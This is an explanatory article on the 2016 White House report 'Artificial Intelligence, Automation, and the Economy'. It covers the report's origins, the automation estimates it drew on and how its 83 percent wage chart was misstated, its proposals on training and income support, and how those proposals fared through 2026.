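# The 2016 White House report "Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy"

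## How the report came about, 2013 to 2016

*Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* is a report by the US Executive Office of the President on how automation driven by artificial intelligence (AI) would affect American jobs, wages and growth, and how public policy should respond. The Obama White House released it on 20 December 2016, a month before the administration left office. Readers remember it mainly for one bar chart, which shows automation threatening 83 percent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour, 31 percent of those paying $20 to $40, and 4 percent of those paying more. That chart, and the report's range of 9 to 47 percent for the share of all jobs under threat, came from two earlier studies.

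Staff from five White House offices wrote the report: the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the Office of Management and Budget, the National Economic Council and the Domestic Policy Council. Five officials, none of them from the Office of Management and Budget, signed the opening letter: Jason Furman, chair of the CEA; John Holdren, director of OSTP; Cecilia Muñoz, director of the Domestic Policy Council; Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer; and Jeffrey Zients, director of the National Economic Council.

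### From workshops to a report

The work began on 3 May 2016, when the White House announced what it later called the Future of AI Initiative. Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, set out the plan in a post titled *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that AI would "create new jobs while phasing out some old ones" and that this made federal training programmes more important. The plan consisted of four public workshops and a new subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. According to Inside Privacy's *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Workshops and Working Group* (2016), the National Economic Council was to co-host two of the workshops, so economists were involved from the start.

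Officials planned four workshops with researchers and the public, then added a fifth. The workshops covered law and governance in Seattle, social good in Washington, emerging topics in Palo Alto (the added workshop), safety and control in Pittsburgh, and social and economic impacts in New York on 7 July. More than 2,000 people attended in person. The science office also invited public comments through a formal request for information and received 161 responses.

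The first product was the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), dated 12 October. It covers regulation, research funding, fairness, safety and weapons, and devotes about a page to the economy. In the covering letter, Holdren and Smith promised a follow-on report on jobs "in the coming months". The White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), a web post that staff published under the same title as the December report on the day of its release, is more definite. It says the October report had recommended a study of the economic effects by the end of the year.

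The October summary already contained the central finding, citing CEA analysis that automation would hit lower-wage jobs hardest and might widen the pay gap between more and less educated workers. The December report added the detail and the policy programme. In October, Holdren and Smith called it "very unlikely" that machines would reach broad, human-level intelligence within 20 years. The December letter, which both also signed, omits the word "very".

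### Frey and Osborne's 47 percent

The higher of the two estimates comes from *The Future of Employment*, a 2013 working paper by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the engineer Michael Osborne, both at Oxford. They asked which existing occupations computers and computer-controlled machines could take over, given recent progress in machine learning and mobile robotics. A journal published a version online in September 2016, but the White House economists cited the working paper.

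Frey and Osborne started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database describing the tasks, skills and abilities of each occupation. The 2010 edition listed 903 occupations. They merged the finer categories to match the codes the government uses to report employment and wages, and dropped occupations with missing data. That left 702 occupations and about 138 million jobs, or 97 percent of total employment.

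They then needed some occupations with a known answer, so they worked with a group of machine learning researchers, drawing on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department. They read the O\*NET task descriptions and labelled 70 occupations by hand, with a 1 for automatable and a 0 for not. For each occupation, they asked whether someone could specify its tasks well enough, given plenty of data, for state-of-the-art equipment to perform them. An occupation got a 1 only if the group considered *all* its tasks automatable, and the group labelled only the occupations it felt most confident about.

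For the other 632 they turned to what they called engineering bottlenecks, the kinds of work that they expected machines to find hard for another decade or two. They picked nine O\*NET variables to stand for these:

- perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and how often the job involves cramped spaces and awkward positions;
- creative intelligence: originality, and knowledge of the fine arts;
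- social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

Nearly all of these have a rating for the level of ability a job demands, so each occupation can be described as a list of nine numbers. The scale for manual dexterity ranges from screwing in a light bulb to performing open-heart surgery.

Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical classifier to relate the nine numbers to the 70 labels. It gives each occupation a hidden score *f*, which can take any value, and converts it into a probability between 0 and 1 with the logistic formula *P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*)). A score of zero gives a probability of one half, and higher scores give probabilities closer to 1. They estimated *f* with a Gaussian process, a method that does not assume the relationship has a fixed shape, such as a straight line. Roughly, an occupation's score depends most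 on the labelled occupations with similar ratings. If there are none, the probability moves towards one half, so a value near one half can mean either that an occupation is "half automatable" or that it is unlike any the group labelled.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and predicting the labels of the other half, across 100 random splits. It scored 0.894 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.827 for a simpler linear model. This good result shows that the group's judgements consistently followed a pattern in the O\*NET ratings, but not that they were right, because nobody could yet observe which occupations machines would take over.

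Frey and Osborne then trained the classifier on all 70 labels and used it to estimate the probability of automation for all 702 occupations, including the 70 labelled by hand. For some of those 70, its estimate differed from the experts' label. Frey and Osborne considered this an advantage because they treated the hand labels as noisy.

| Occupation | Hand label | Automation probability |
|---|---|---|
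| Physicians and surgeons | 0 | 0.0042 |
| Lawyers | 0 | 0.035 |
| Surveyors | 1 | 0.38 |
| Light truck and delivery drivers | 1 | 0.69 |
| Heavy truck drivers | none | 0.79 |
| Waiters and waitresses | 0 | 0.94 |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | none | 0.98 |
| Telemarketers | none | 0.99 |

The group was confident enough about waiters to include them among its 70 occupations, and judged that machines could not do the whole job, but the classifier gave the occupation a 0.94 probability of being automatable.

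In the last step, Frey and Osborne classed an occupation as high risk if its automation probability exceeded 0.7 and low risk if it fell below 0.3, then added up the 2010 employment in each group. High-risk occupations held 47 percent of American jobs, medium-risk ones 19 percent and low-risk ones 33 percent. All of an occupation's jobs went into the same group, so the 47 percent includes every heavy truck driver but no delivery drivers. Delivery driving had a probability of 0.69, just below the cutoff, although the experts had labelled it fully automatable.

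Frey and Osborne's total refers to jobs that machines could do "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They did not estimate how many jobs would actually be lost, and they left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance, all of which affect whether an employer automates. The Executive Office of the President described their work less carefully, saying that a panel of AI experts had classified occupations by how likely AI was to replace them. In fact, the experts had given yes-or-no answers for a tenth of the occupations, and the classifier had produced the likelihoods.

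### Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn's 9 percent

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) produced the lower estimate in direct reply to the higher one. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, they objected that machines take over tasks, not occupations, and that two people with the same job title often do rather different work. The White House report attributes the study to researchers at the OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD commissioned and published it, but the three economists worked at the ZEW research centre in Mannheim.

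They used PIAAC, an international survey of adult skills in which individual workers report what they do at work, instead of one average description per occupation. They attached Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities to the American respondents. The survey records occupations only in broad groups, each of which contains many of Frey and Osborne's 702 occupations, so they gave every respondent all the probabilities that might apply and used a statistical procedure to weight them. The procedure predicts a worker's automation probability from the person's tasks, education, income, sector, firm size and a few other traits. It then gives more weight to the candidate values closest to the prediction, and repeats both steps until the weights settle.

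The result is an automation probability for each worker. Jobs that involve cooperating with colleagues or influencing other people score lower, as do jobs with high educational requirements. Jobs that involve a lot of selling, exchanging information or using fingers and hands score higher. Using the same 70 percent cut-off, Arntz and colleagues found that only 9 percent of American workers were at high risk. The average across the 21 countries they studied was also 9 percent, ranging from 6 percent in Korea and Estonia to 12 percent in Germany and Austria. A later OECD paper that used a similar approach found 14 percent across 32 countries, according to The Economist's *A study finds nearly half of jobs are vulnerable to automation*.

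Bookkeeping is an example of how the gap arises. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks an automation probability of 0.98, so all of them count toward the 47 percent. Arntz and colleagues looked up what these clerks do in a separate American survey with finer occupation codes, and found that only 24 percent do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. The other 76 percent spend at least some of their time on tasks that both teams considered hard to automate. Scoring workers individually, rather than by occupation, therefore lowers the probability for most clerks. The 24 percent is an illustration, not an estimate of how many clerks are at high risk. Among retail salespeople, whom Frey and Osborne put at 0.92, only 4 percent work without both kinds of contact.

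The argument is persuasive against the idea that whole occupations vanish at once, but less reassuring about the number of jobs. If software takes over the bookkeeping and leaves the conversations with clients, an office with four clerks may need only one, even though each of the four had tasks that no machine could do. Whether that happens depends on how much work there is and how easily a firm can rearrange it, and neither study measures these factors.

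Arntz and colleagues trained their model on Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so the 9 percent and 47 percent figures both depend on the same 70 hand labels and the same view, from around 2013, of what would be hard for machines to do. Part of the drop from 47 to 9 percent may be statistical. A regression's predictions tend to fall closer to the average than the values it was fitted to, which leaves fewer workers above the fixed 70 percent cut-off for high risk. Arntz and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in tasks within occupations. Those differences surely matter, but comparing the two totals cannot show how much of the drop comes from each effect.

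The White House wrote that estimates "range from 9 to 47 percent". The difference comes from two ways of counting applied to the same set of expert opinions about technical feasibility, so the range is not a margin of error around a forecast. Arntz and colleagues warned against treating even their own lower figure as expected job losses, because firms adopt technology slowly, workers switch to other tasks, and new technology also creates some demand for labour.

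### Skill-biased technical change

The two studies give different estimates of how many jobs are at risk but agree on which workers hold them, and the White House economists based their forecast on that shared finding. They framed it with an older idea from labour economics, skill-biased technical change, in which new technology raises demand for more skilled workers relative to less skilled ones. Technology does not always have this effect. Frey and Osborne give the example of nineteenth-century plough-making, where two men in an artisan's shop needed 118 hours of labour to make a plough, while a mechanised factory needed under four, split among 52 workers with narrow tasks. Such machines replaced craft skill, whereas computers in the late twentieth century took over routine work such as filing and switchboard operation and made analytical work more productive, which raised the relative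 pay of graduates.

The Executive Office of the President expected AI to continue that trend over the following decade. Frey and Osborne had interpreted their own results somewhat differently. They wrote that computers had so far reduced jobs in the middle of the pay scale while low-paid service work grew, and predicted that the next wave of automation would instead affect the lowest-paid jobs. On either interpretation the best-paid workers are the safest, because their occupations demand originality, negotiation and persuasion, which Frey and Osborne chose as bottlenecks to automation. The forecast therefore holds only as long as those skills remain harder to automate than keeping accounts, driving trucks and waiting tables.

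## What the report estimated in December 2016

### The wage chart

The CEA had already published the December report's three wage figures in February 2016, in *Technology and Innovation*, a chapter of its annual *Economic Report of the President*. Figure 5-15 in that chapter has a bar at 0.83 for occupations that paid less than $20 an hour, one at 0.31 for those that paid $20 to $40, and one at 0.04 for those that paid more than $40.

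To make the chart, CEA staff matched each occupation's median hourly wage in 2010 to the automation probability that Frey and Osborne had given the occupation. They sorted the occupations into the three pay bands and found the median probability in each, so 0.83 is the automation probability of the middle occupation in the lowest band. The chart is accurately titled "Probability of Automation by an Occupation's Median Hourly Wage", since it does not use individuals' pay. A waiter who earns $30 an hour still belongs to the lowest band if the typical waiter earns less than $20.

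The December report reused the same numbers but described them differently. The Executive Office of the President wrote that 83 percent of jobs paying under $20 an hour "would come under pressure from automation". Figure 3a is titled "Share of Jobs with High Probability of Automation", but its vertical axis is still labeled "Median Probability of Automation, Percent". These are different quantities, and the axis label is almost certainly right, because a fresh count of high-risk jobs would be very unlikely to give 83, 31 and 4 percent again. Furman (2016) also showed the same bars under the original title in *Is This Time Different?*, slides for a talk eight days before the report's release.

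An invented example shows how far apart the two quantities can be. Suppose a pay band contains five occupations and 10 million jobs:

| Occupation | Automation probability | Jobs (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.83 | 1 |
| D | 0.50 | 4 |
| E | 0.10 | 4 |

The median of the five probabilities is 0.83. Only A, B and C are above 0.7, the cut-off for high risk, and they account for 2 million jobs, or 20 percent of the band. Calling 83 percent of the band's jobs high risk would overstate the share fourfold. With other employment numbers, the true share could be higher than 83 percent, because the median does not depend on how many jobs each occupation has.

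The February chapter does not state whether the CEA weighted the occupations by employment. If it did, at least half of low-paid jobs were in occupations with a probability of automation of 0.83 or more. That would be striking, but it would not mean that 83 percent of jobs would be automated. In the invented band, weighting by employment lowers the median to 0.50.

The chart's downward slope is better supported than the heights of its bars. Frey and Osborne had already plotted wages against automation probability, with and without employment weights, and reported a strong negative relationship. The economist Rob Seamans showed the CEA's data with one dot per occupation in his May 2016 slides, *Robotics, Automation and the Economy*. He picked out tax preparers, telemarketers and cashiers at the risky, low-paid end and podiatrists, civil engineers and clergy among the safest. He also described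 the probabilities as a "subjective, forward-looking measure", a warning that the December chart lacks.

The estimate was already being misstated well before December. Reporting on a speech Furman gave in July, Nextgov's *Make Less Than $20 an Hour?* (2016) said that 83 percent of low-paid jobs were "considered likely to be automated". By September Furman was also describing the figure as a share of jobs, in his own Nextgov article, *How to Protect Workers From Job-Stealing Robots* (2016). A year after the report, Furman (2017), in *Should We Be Reassured If Automation in the Future Looks Like Automation*, gave it as 83 percent of *occupations*, above a chart that again had the correct title. The share-of-jobs wording lasted, and the Council on Foreign Relations, in *Technology and Work*, credited the CEA with an estimate that more than 80 percent of jobs paying under $20 an hour "could be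 automated".

### From occupations to workers

Journalists made a different mistake as soon as the February chapter appeared. The Washington Examiner's *White House: Robots are coming for low-wage workers' jobs* (2016) opened with an "83 percent chance" that robots would take over low-wage workers' jobs in the years ahead. HuffPost's *White House Predicts Robots May Take Over Many Jobs That Pay $20 Per Hour* and Fox 5 DC's *Automation, robots pose threat to low-wage paying jobs* presented all three bars as a worker's odds of losing a job.

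These accounts at least treated the number as a probability, but they presented it as the chance that a particular person would lose their job. Frey and Osborne had estimated whether machines could do an occupation's work. Furman may have encouraged the reporters' reading when he told them on the day of publication that the risk of a robot taking your job "varies enormously based on what your salary is". In December, the Washington Examiner's *White House warns that cashiers, drivers could lose jobs to robots* still presented the 83 percent chance as a personal risk in its story on the new report.

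Within two days of the February release, Salim Furth, an economist at the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, called the percentages guesses. In *The Truth About Low-Wage Jobs and Robots*, Furth (2016) objected that Frey and Osborne's group had labelled 70 occupations as certain or impossible to automate without including any that machines had already taken over. The group gave loan officers, for instance, a 100 percent chance of automation. Furth wrote that if the group had chosen 50 percent instead, the overall results "would have changed radically".

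Furth also objected that occupations are not fixed bundles of tasks. Doctors and nurses have kept their jobs through repeated changes of equipment, though some who cannot work with computers may lose theirs. His other objection was that machines cost money. A teenage cashier can notice an unhappy customer, spot a shoplifter or clear debris from the car park, and an employer will buy a robot only if it does the job better and more cheaply. Furth added that minimum wages and mandatory benefits would make employers more likely to choose the robot. He was still willing to keep the ranking of occupations from most to least automatable.

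If the ranking is sound, it still supports the CEA's claim that low-paid occupations are easier to automate than high-paid ones, but a ranking alone cannot support a specific figure such as 83 percent.

The December report answered part of this criticism. It added the 9 percent estimate from Arntz and colleagues alongside Frey and Osborne's 47 percent, and included the task-based argument behind the lower estimate, which was also Furth's point about doctors. It also said that millions of people would face hardship "if" the threatened jobs turned into actual displacement. It didn't resolve the problem of guesswork, since the 9 percent estimate depends on the same 70 labels. It left the three wage figures unchanged, under a worse title.

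"Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy" compared the possible job losses with normal turnover. In a typical quarter, businesses that shrink or close destroy about 6 percent of American jobs, while others create slightly more. If all of Frey and Osborne's 47 percent disappeared at an even pace over 10 to 20 years, the loss would be roughly 0.6 to 1.2 percent of jobs per quarter. The comparison is a little too comforting, because a waiter whose restaurant closes can usually wait tables somewhere else. The report allowed for this by noting that the outcome would depend on the speed of change and on whether the losses fell on occupations that are hard to leave.

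### Education

A second chart in the December report shows Arntz and colleagues' estimates of the share of workers at each education level who are in highly automatable jobs. The share is 44 percent for people who did not finish high school, 19 percent for those who did, 8 percent for holders of a trade-school certificate and 6 percent for those with a two-year associate's degree. It is 1 percent for people with a bachelor's degree and rounds to zero for those with a graduate degree.

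These figures are shares of workers, unlike the wage bars, so the two charts do not belong on the same scale. Both rest on Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so the second is not an independent check on the first. Still, the gradient appeared again under a different method that cut the total share at risk from 47 to 9 percent, and Furman later gave this as a reason to worry more about who was at risk than about how many.

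The White House economists concluded that demand for less skilled workers would fall sharply, while demand for more skilled workers would barely fall. They expected much of the harm to come through lower pay. As Furman had explained in September, the 83 percent of jobs "will not simply disappear", but wages in low-paid work might have to fall for people to stay competitive with machines. He later said he worried that this time "could be the same" as recent decades, when the relative wages of less educated Americans had dropped and many men without a degree had left the labour force.

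### The driving jobs

The report gives an estimate for only one specific technology, automated vehicles. The CEA did its own analysis instead of using Frey and Osborne's scores, and estimated that self-driving vehicles could threaten or substantially alter 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs.

Staff first searched official occupation descriptions for jobs that consist largely of driving and involve little leading or coordinating of other people. They found five such occupations and added self-employed ride-sharing drivers. For each group, they set a "replacement weight", the proportion of its jobs under threat, and multiplied it by the number of jobs.

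| Occupation | Jobs in May 2015 (thousands) | Replacement weight | Jobs threatened (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers | 1,678 | 0.80–1.00 | 1,343–1,678 |
| Light truck and delivery drivers | 827 | 0.20–0.60 | 165–496 |
| School and special-client bus drivers | 506 | 0.30–0.40 | 152–202 |
| Self-employed ride-sharing drivers | 364 | 0.90–1.00 | 328–364 |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 181 | 0.60–1.00 | 109–181 |
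| Transit and intercity bus drivers | 169 | 0.60–1.00 | 101–169 |
| Total | 3,724 | | 2,197–3,090 |

The weights reflect drivers' other duties. School-bus drivers also look after children, and a self-driving bus still needs an adult on board, so the CEA expected most of these jobs to remain but gradually become child care. Intercity bus drivers have fewer other duties, so their weight is higher. Delivery drivers also have to carry parcels to the door, and their weight starts at 0.20.

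This is a better way to count jobs than the all-or-nothing method behind the 47 percent, because an occupation can be partly at risk. The weights, however, are judgements. The CEA drew on job descriptions, case studies and surveys of existing and planned technology, but published no formula for turning them into a number. The weight for heavy truck drivers affects the result most, because they make up more than half of the total at both ends of the range. Halving their lower weight, from 0.80 to 0.40, would reduce the bottom of the range from 2.2 million to about 1.5 million. The ride-sharing figure is also uncertain because the CEA extrapolated it from Uber's rapid early growth, and it includes people who drove part-time.

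The CEA cautioned that the estimate is gross, so it leaves out any jobs that cheaper transport might create, for example in warehouses and order fulfilment. It also gave no date for the changes, which "may take years or decades" because companies adopt a technology some time after it becomes possible. The estimate includes "altered" jobs, which drivers would not necessarily lose.

The count excludes some effects. Sales representatives and inspectors who drive between appointments could become more productive by doing paperwork on the way. Displaced drivers looking for new work could push down wages in other occupations. Truck and delivery drivers also had more to lose than most, because they earned more than other workers with the same education and might not find similar pay elsewhere.

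The report also predicted that automation would reach drivers before housecleaners. Both jobs require relatively little education, and automating either would take a machine that can navigate a cluttered, changing space. But a driver has a destination and traffic rules to follow, whereas "clean the house" is a much vaguer instruction.

### Too little automation

Despite these warnings, the report took the view that the United States had too little automation. Furman said that his biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough" of it. Growth in output per hour had slowed in 30 of 31 advanced economies. In the United States it fell from 2.5 percent a year in the decade after 1995 to 1.0 percent in the decade after 2005. Weaker investment and slower growth in total factor productivity each explained much of the slowdown. Total factor productivity growth is the part of output growth that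 extra capital and better-qualified labour cannot account for, and new technology can raise it.

The same numbers were evidence that robots were not yet replacing people on a large scale. Furman reasoned in September that if they were, the economy would be producing more with fewer workers. Instead, productivity was barely growing, and private employers had added 15 million jobs since early 2010. This is a fair reading of 2016, but it has no bearing on what later technology might do.

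The report predicted that higher productivity would bring higher wages and more leisure in the long run, as it had when farming fell from almost half of American employment in 1870 to less than 2 percent. Its outlook was less confident for people caught in the transition. It cited research by Steven Davis and Till von Wachter on workers who had lost their jobs through events such as plant closures. Ten or more years later, these workers still earned at least 10 percent less than before.

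### New jobs and human advantages

The CEA named four kinds of work that AI might create directly:

- *Engagement*: working alongside AI, like a health worker who explains a computer-assisted cancer diagnosis to the patient, or a courier who carries parcels the last 100 feet from a self-driving van.
- *Development*: building AI systems and collecting the data to train them. The CEA included philosophers and sociologists here, to advise on ethics and social effects.
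- *Supervision*: testing, licensing and repairing AI systems, and stepping in when a decision raises moral questions.
- *Response to paradigm shifts*: adapting the surroundings to the technology, as when planners redesign streets for self-driving cars.

The report expected further jobs to come indirectly, as people with higher incomes spent more on restaurants, shops and crafts. It gave no numbers for any of these gains, so readers could not compare them with the 2.2 to 3.1 million driving jobs or with the estimates of 9 and 47 percent of all employment.

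The list is based on what the White House economists thought people would continue to do better than machines. They named social intelligence, general intelligence, creativity and human judgement, and added manual dexterity because robots were still clumsy. They thought judgement would become more valuable as machines made better predictions, because someone would still have to decide between competing goals. Most of these strengths are associated with well-paid, highly educated occupations, which fits the wage chart. But plenty of low-paid work, including housecleaning, depends on dexterity, so by the report's own reasoning some low-wage workers were less exposed to automation than the 83 percent figure suggests.

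A box titled "The End of Work?" considers the possibility that these advantages would not last. Earlier machines added to people's strength, speed or ability to calculate, but AI might reproduce intelligence itself, and then it might not help many workers at all. The report cites early signs in translation, basic writing and even music composition. It also discusses Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's idea of "superstar-biased technological change", in which the gains go to a group much smaller than the highly skilled because a few winners take most of each digital market. In the extreme case, society would need a way other than wages to distribute income. The report calls this scenario speculative and gives no probability for it. Its forecasts for the coming decade assume that it does not happen.

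### Incentives and institutions

One passage in the report conflicts with its own forecast. The White House economists wrote that companies develop the technologies that promise the most profit, which gives them a reason to replace expensive labour. Nineteenth-century manufacturers had replaced skilled artisans partly because artisans were scarce and costly. By 2016 the costly workers were college graduates, whose pay advantage over people with only a high school degree had been growing for decades. The economists cited medical imaging systems that let staff with moderate training make diagnoses that once required a specialist, and tax software that let less skilled preparers replace certified accountants.

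Frey and Osborne's scores don't account for such incentives. If profit has enough influence on what gets invented, the link between low pay and high automation risk could weaken or reverse. The report said only that AI's path "may shift and change", and kept its forecast that low-paid workers would suffer most.

They put more weight on a second reason for doubting that technology determines the outcome, which was that rich countries had access to much the same machines, yet their labour markets had developed differently. According to Furman's September article, the top 1 percent received 18 percent of all income in the United States but less than 10 percent in France, Italy and Japan. The share of men aged 25 to 54 who had a job or were looking for one had fallen in the United States from 98 percent in the 1950s to 88 percent, while in Switzerland it was still 96 percent. The economists attributed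 such gaps to differences in schooling, collective bargaining, minimum wages and help for people between jobs.

The comparison is good evidence that the same technology can produce quite different results, but weaker evidence for any particular policy, because these countries differ in many other ways. It also covers only the era of computers and industrial robots, so it cannot show that good institutions would be enough if AI replaced most human work, a scenario the report discusses in a speculative box.

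The report put the most stress on the gap in active labour market policies, which is public spending on training, job-search help and similar aid to get people into work. In 2014 the United States spent 0.1 percent of its national income on them, compared with an average of 0.6 percent in the other OECD countries. The US share was less than half what it had been 30 years earlier.

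## What the report proposed, how it was received and what became of the proposals

The second half of the December report proposes three strategies: invest in AI, educate and train Americans for future jobs, and help workers through the transition. Much of this repeated proposals that President Obama had already put to Congress. The Executive Office of the President acknowledged that most of these measures would matter "regardless of AI-driven automation". This was sensible, because the measures would still be useful if its forecast proved wrong. Unemployment benefits, for example, help laid-off workers whether they lost the job because of software, imports or a recession. The report was also using AI as a new argument for policies that Congress had so far not passed.

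### Research, schools and training

The White House asked for more federal money for AI research but did not say how much. Staff recommended using AI to defend computer networks and detect fraud, and wanted more women and minorities in the field. They warned that hiring software trained on a firm's current employees might exclude applicants unlike those employees. They also worried about competition, because a company with most of a market's customer data could use AI to improve its product faster than any newcomer.

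The report's education strategy starts with early education for four-year-olds. The United States ranked 28th of 38 countries for the share of four-year-olds enrolled, and children from poor families started kindergarten more than a year behind their peers in language. For school leavers, Obama had proposed two free years of community college, which could help 9 million more students if every state took part. Preschool takes well over a decade to affect the labour market, so the main proposal for people already working was job training.

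The largest federal training programme, under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, cost about $3 billion a year and trained about 175,000 people. The White House wanted to raise funding sixfold, to $18 billion, and worked out the effect in a footnote by assuming a cost of $6,000 a person:

($18 billion − $3 billion) ÷ $6,000 = 2.5 million more people a year

That is close to the number of driving jobs that the CEA thought automated vehicles could threaten or alter. But the calculation holds only if every new dollar goes to training, and the existing programme also paid for other services, such as job-search help. Its $3 billion came to about $17,000 per person trained. At that rate, another $15 billion would train about 875,000 people.

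The increase was also small for an economy of nearly $19 trillion. It would have raised American spending on active labour market policies from 0.1 percent of national income to about 0.2 percent, still only a third of the average for other OECD members.

The report acknowledged that governments had historically collected very little data on whether trainees found work, and it favored tying future funding to results. The evidence was firmer for employment services such as job-search assistance, which cost less than training. Evaluations typically found that these services got people back to work one or two weeks sooner.

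### Income support, pay and taxes

States run their own unemployment insurance schemes, and by 2016 fewer than one in three unemployed Americans received benefits. Obama wanted every state to offer 26 weeks, with up to 52 more in states that had high unemployment or were losing jobs quickly. The extra weeks would give people time to retrain and support spending in towns after mass layoffs. Fewer than 20 states had enough reserves to last a year of recession, so the system also needed more secure funding. The White House also favoured work-sharing, in which an employer cuts hours instead of jobs and the affected staff draw partial benefits.

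Wage insurance was meant for people who found new work at lower pay. It would replace up to half of the lost wages, so a driver who went from $25 an hour to $19 could receive up to $3 an hour. Workers with more than 20 years' experience in their old job typically took a pay cut of nearly a quarter. Without the insurance, some would hold out for a better offer or give up looking.

Other proposals aimed to raise pay directly. One was to increase the federal minimum wage, which had lost nearly a quarter of its value since 1968 after adjusting for inflation. The White House cited an estimate that an increase could lift at least 4.6 million people out of poverty. A new Labor Department rule would have extended overtime pay to 4.2 million more workers, but a court had already blocked it. The report also proposed strengthening unions, because displaced workers looking for jobs elsewhere would weaken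 all workers' bargaining position.

The White House economists argued for a higher minimum wage but did not answer Furth's objection that it would make robots more attractive to employers, even though they considered low-paid jobs the most at risk from automation.

"Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy" raised the concern that AI could shift income from wages to profits and investments, which go mostly to the rich and are often taxed at lower rates. Obama had proposed a top rate of 28 percent on capital gains and dividends, a higher estate tax, and an end to the rule that lets heirs avoid tax on gains made during the previous owner's lifetime. None of these proposals specifically taxed robots or AI.

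In a single sentence, the report suggests responses to job losses well beyond those caused by earlier technologies: job creation schemes, new support for training, a stronger safety net and further measures against inequality. It gives no cost estimates and does not specify what level of job losses would trigger these measures. Elsewhere, staff wrote that unemployment insurance might need a significant upgrade if losses approached Frey and Osborne's estimate. The detailed proposals therefore cover the milder outcomes, and a future government facing severe losses would have had to develop almost all of its response itself.

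### The basic income dispute

The White House rejected the idea of replacing the safety net with a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions attached. Box 3 of the report reprints part of a July 2016 speech by Furman, who argued that the danger of automation was that people would lack the skills for the good jobs it created, or fail to find them, not that most people would become unemployable. Training and help with finding work address that problem directly, whereas he thought a basic income was "premised on giving up" on keeping people in work.

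Jim Pugh of the Universal Income Project, a Californian advocacy group, replied in Wired that Furman's idea of basic income was too narrow, according to BIEN, an international network of basic income supporters. The criticism is fair, because the box considers only a grant that replaces some or all existing benefits, such as food aid or Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes). A grant paid on top of these benefits would let people keep them but would cost much more. People would also keep the grant when they took a job, so people can support it without believing that work is about to disappear.

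Some supporters do believe that. The New Republic's *The Left-Wing Policy That AI Evangelists Suddenly Love* (2025) describes Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work within 30 years. One of its founders, Tamay Besiroglu, expected AI to produce enough wealth to support laid-off workers through a basic income. Furman's objection applies directly to this view, but his alternative would fail in the world Besiroglu expects, because help with finding a job is useless when there are no jobs.

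### Reactions to the report

Reporters covered the report's proposals as well as the jobs at risk. GeekWire led with the safety net and quoted Furman's warning that rolling it back would be riskier during this kind of economic change. Donald Trump was then a month from taking office, and the Republican Congress was expected to review federal aid. Writers at Recode and Inverse doubted that Trump's cabinet would welcome more spending on welfare and education.

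In *The White House Gets It Half Right on Artificial Intelligence*, Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that promotes the use of data and AI, welcomed the proposals on research, higher education and retraining. He thought the White House was wrong to suggest that AI could destroy jobs faster than the economy could adapt, and he dismissed the concern about inequality as speculation. His first criticism is overstated, since the White House economists had called mass job loss speculative. On inequality, he offered no evidence against the finding, in both studies the report drew on, that lower-paid and less-educated workers were at greater risk from automation.

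*The Future of Work Part 2* (2016), a post on the left-leaning blog emptywheel, makes the opposite complaint. It attacks the report's "weak wording and plenty of caveats" and its failure to define AI. The blogger thought that staff had buried the worst news in a box, namely that most of the gains might go to the rich. The blogger also objected that the count of driving jobs left out dispatchers and roadside restaurants that depend on truckers, and doubted that the promised new jobs would suit people with only a high school education, though displaced truck drivers of 45 might find work painting stripes on new roads. This criticism is stronger than Castro's, because the White House had quantified the losses but not the gains.

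The new administration was less concerned about AI's effect on jobs. Axios' *Mnuchin* (2017) reports that on 24 March 2017, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin told an interviewer that AI taking over human jobs was "not even on our radar screen" and was 50 to 100 years away. He said he was "not worried at all" about robots displacing people in the near future. DJ Patil, formerly Obama's chief data scientist, responded by telling people to read the December report, according to Hart's *Tech community "dumbfounded" by Treasury Secretary Mnuchin's dismissal of AI impact*. Lawrence Summers, a former treasury secretary, compared Mnuchin's view to climate change denial.

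A writer for Fortune (2017) watched the recording and defended Mnuchin, arguing that he had meant human-like general intelligence, which many experts also thought was at least 50 years away. Obama's advisers had considered it unlikely within 20 years, but they based their jobs forecast on narrower technologies such as self-driving vehicles. According to Engadget's *Treasury secretary doesn't see AI as a threat to jobs* (2017), Mnuchin did not count these as AI, calling them "real technology we have today". The defence explains his timescale but not why he was unconcerned about the drivers.

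### Training, college and pay since 2016

Congress never provided the sixfold increase in training money, and a decade later lawmakers were proposing far smaller sums. In February 2026 Senator Richard Durbin introduced a bill for workers displaced by automation, which would create new grants and add $40 million a year to an existing fund for dislocated workers, according to congress.wiki's *Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act of 2026* (2026). At $6,000 a person, $40 million would train fewer than 7,000 people. The House version cites a decline in federally supported training, as summarised in Bill Sponsor's *Investing in Tomorrow’s Workforce Act of 2026* (2026).

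Free community college also failed at the federal level. President Biden revived the idea in 2021, but Democrats dropped it from their main spending bill that autumn. The federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, so inflation has continued to reduce its value.

A federal judge in Texas struck down the overtime rule in 2017, and the first Trump administration replaced it with a version that covered fewer workers. The Biden administration issued a broader rule in 2024, but another Texas judge struck it down that November.

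### Trade Adjustment Assistance and wage insurance

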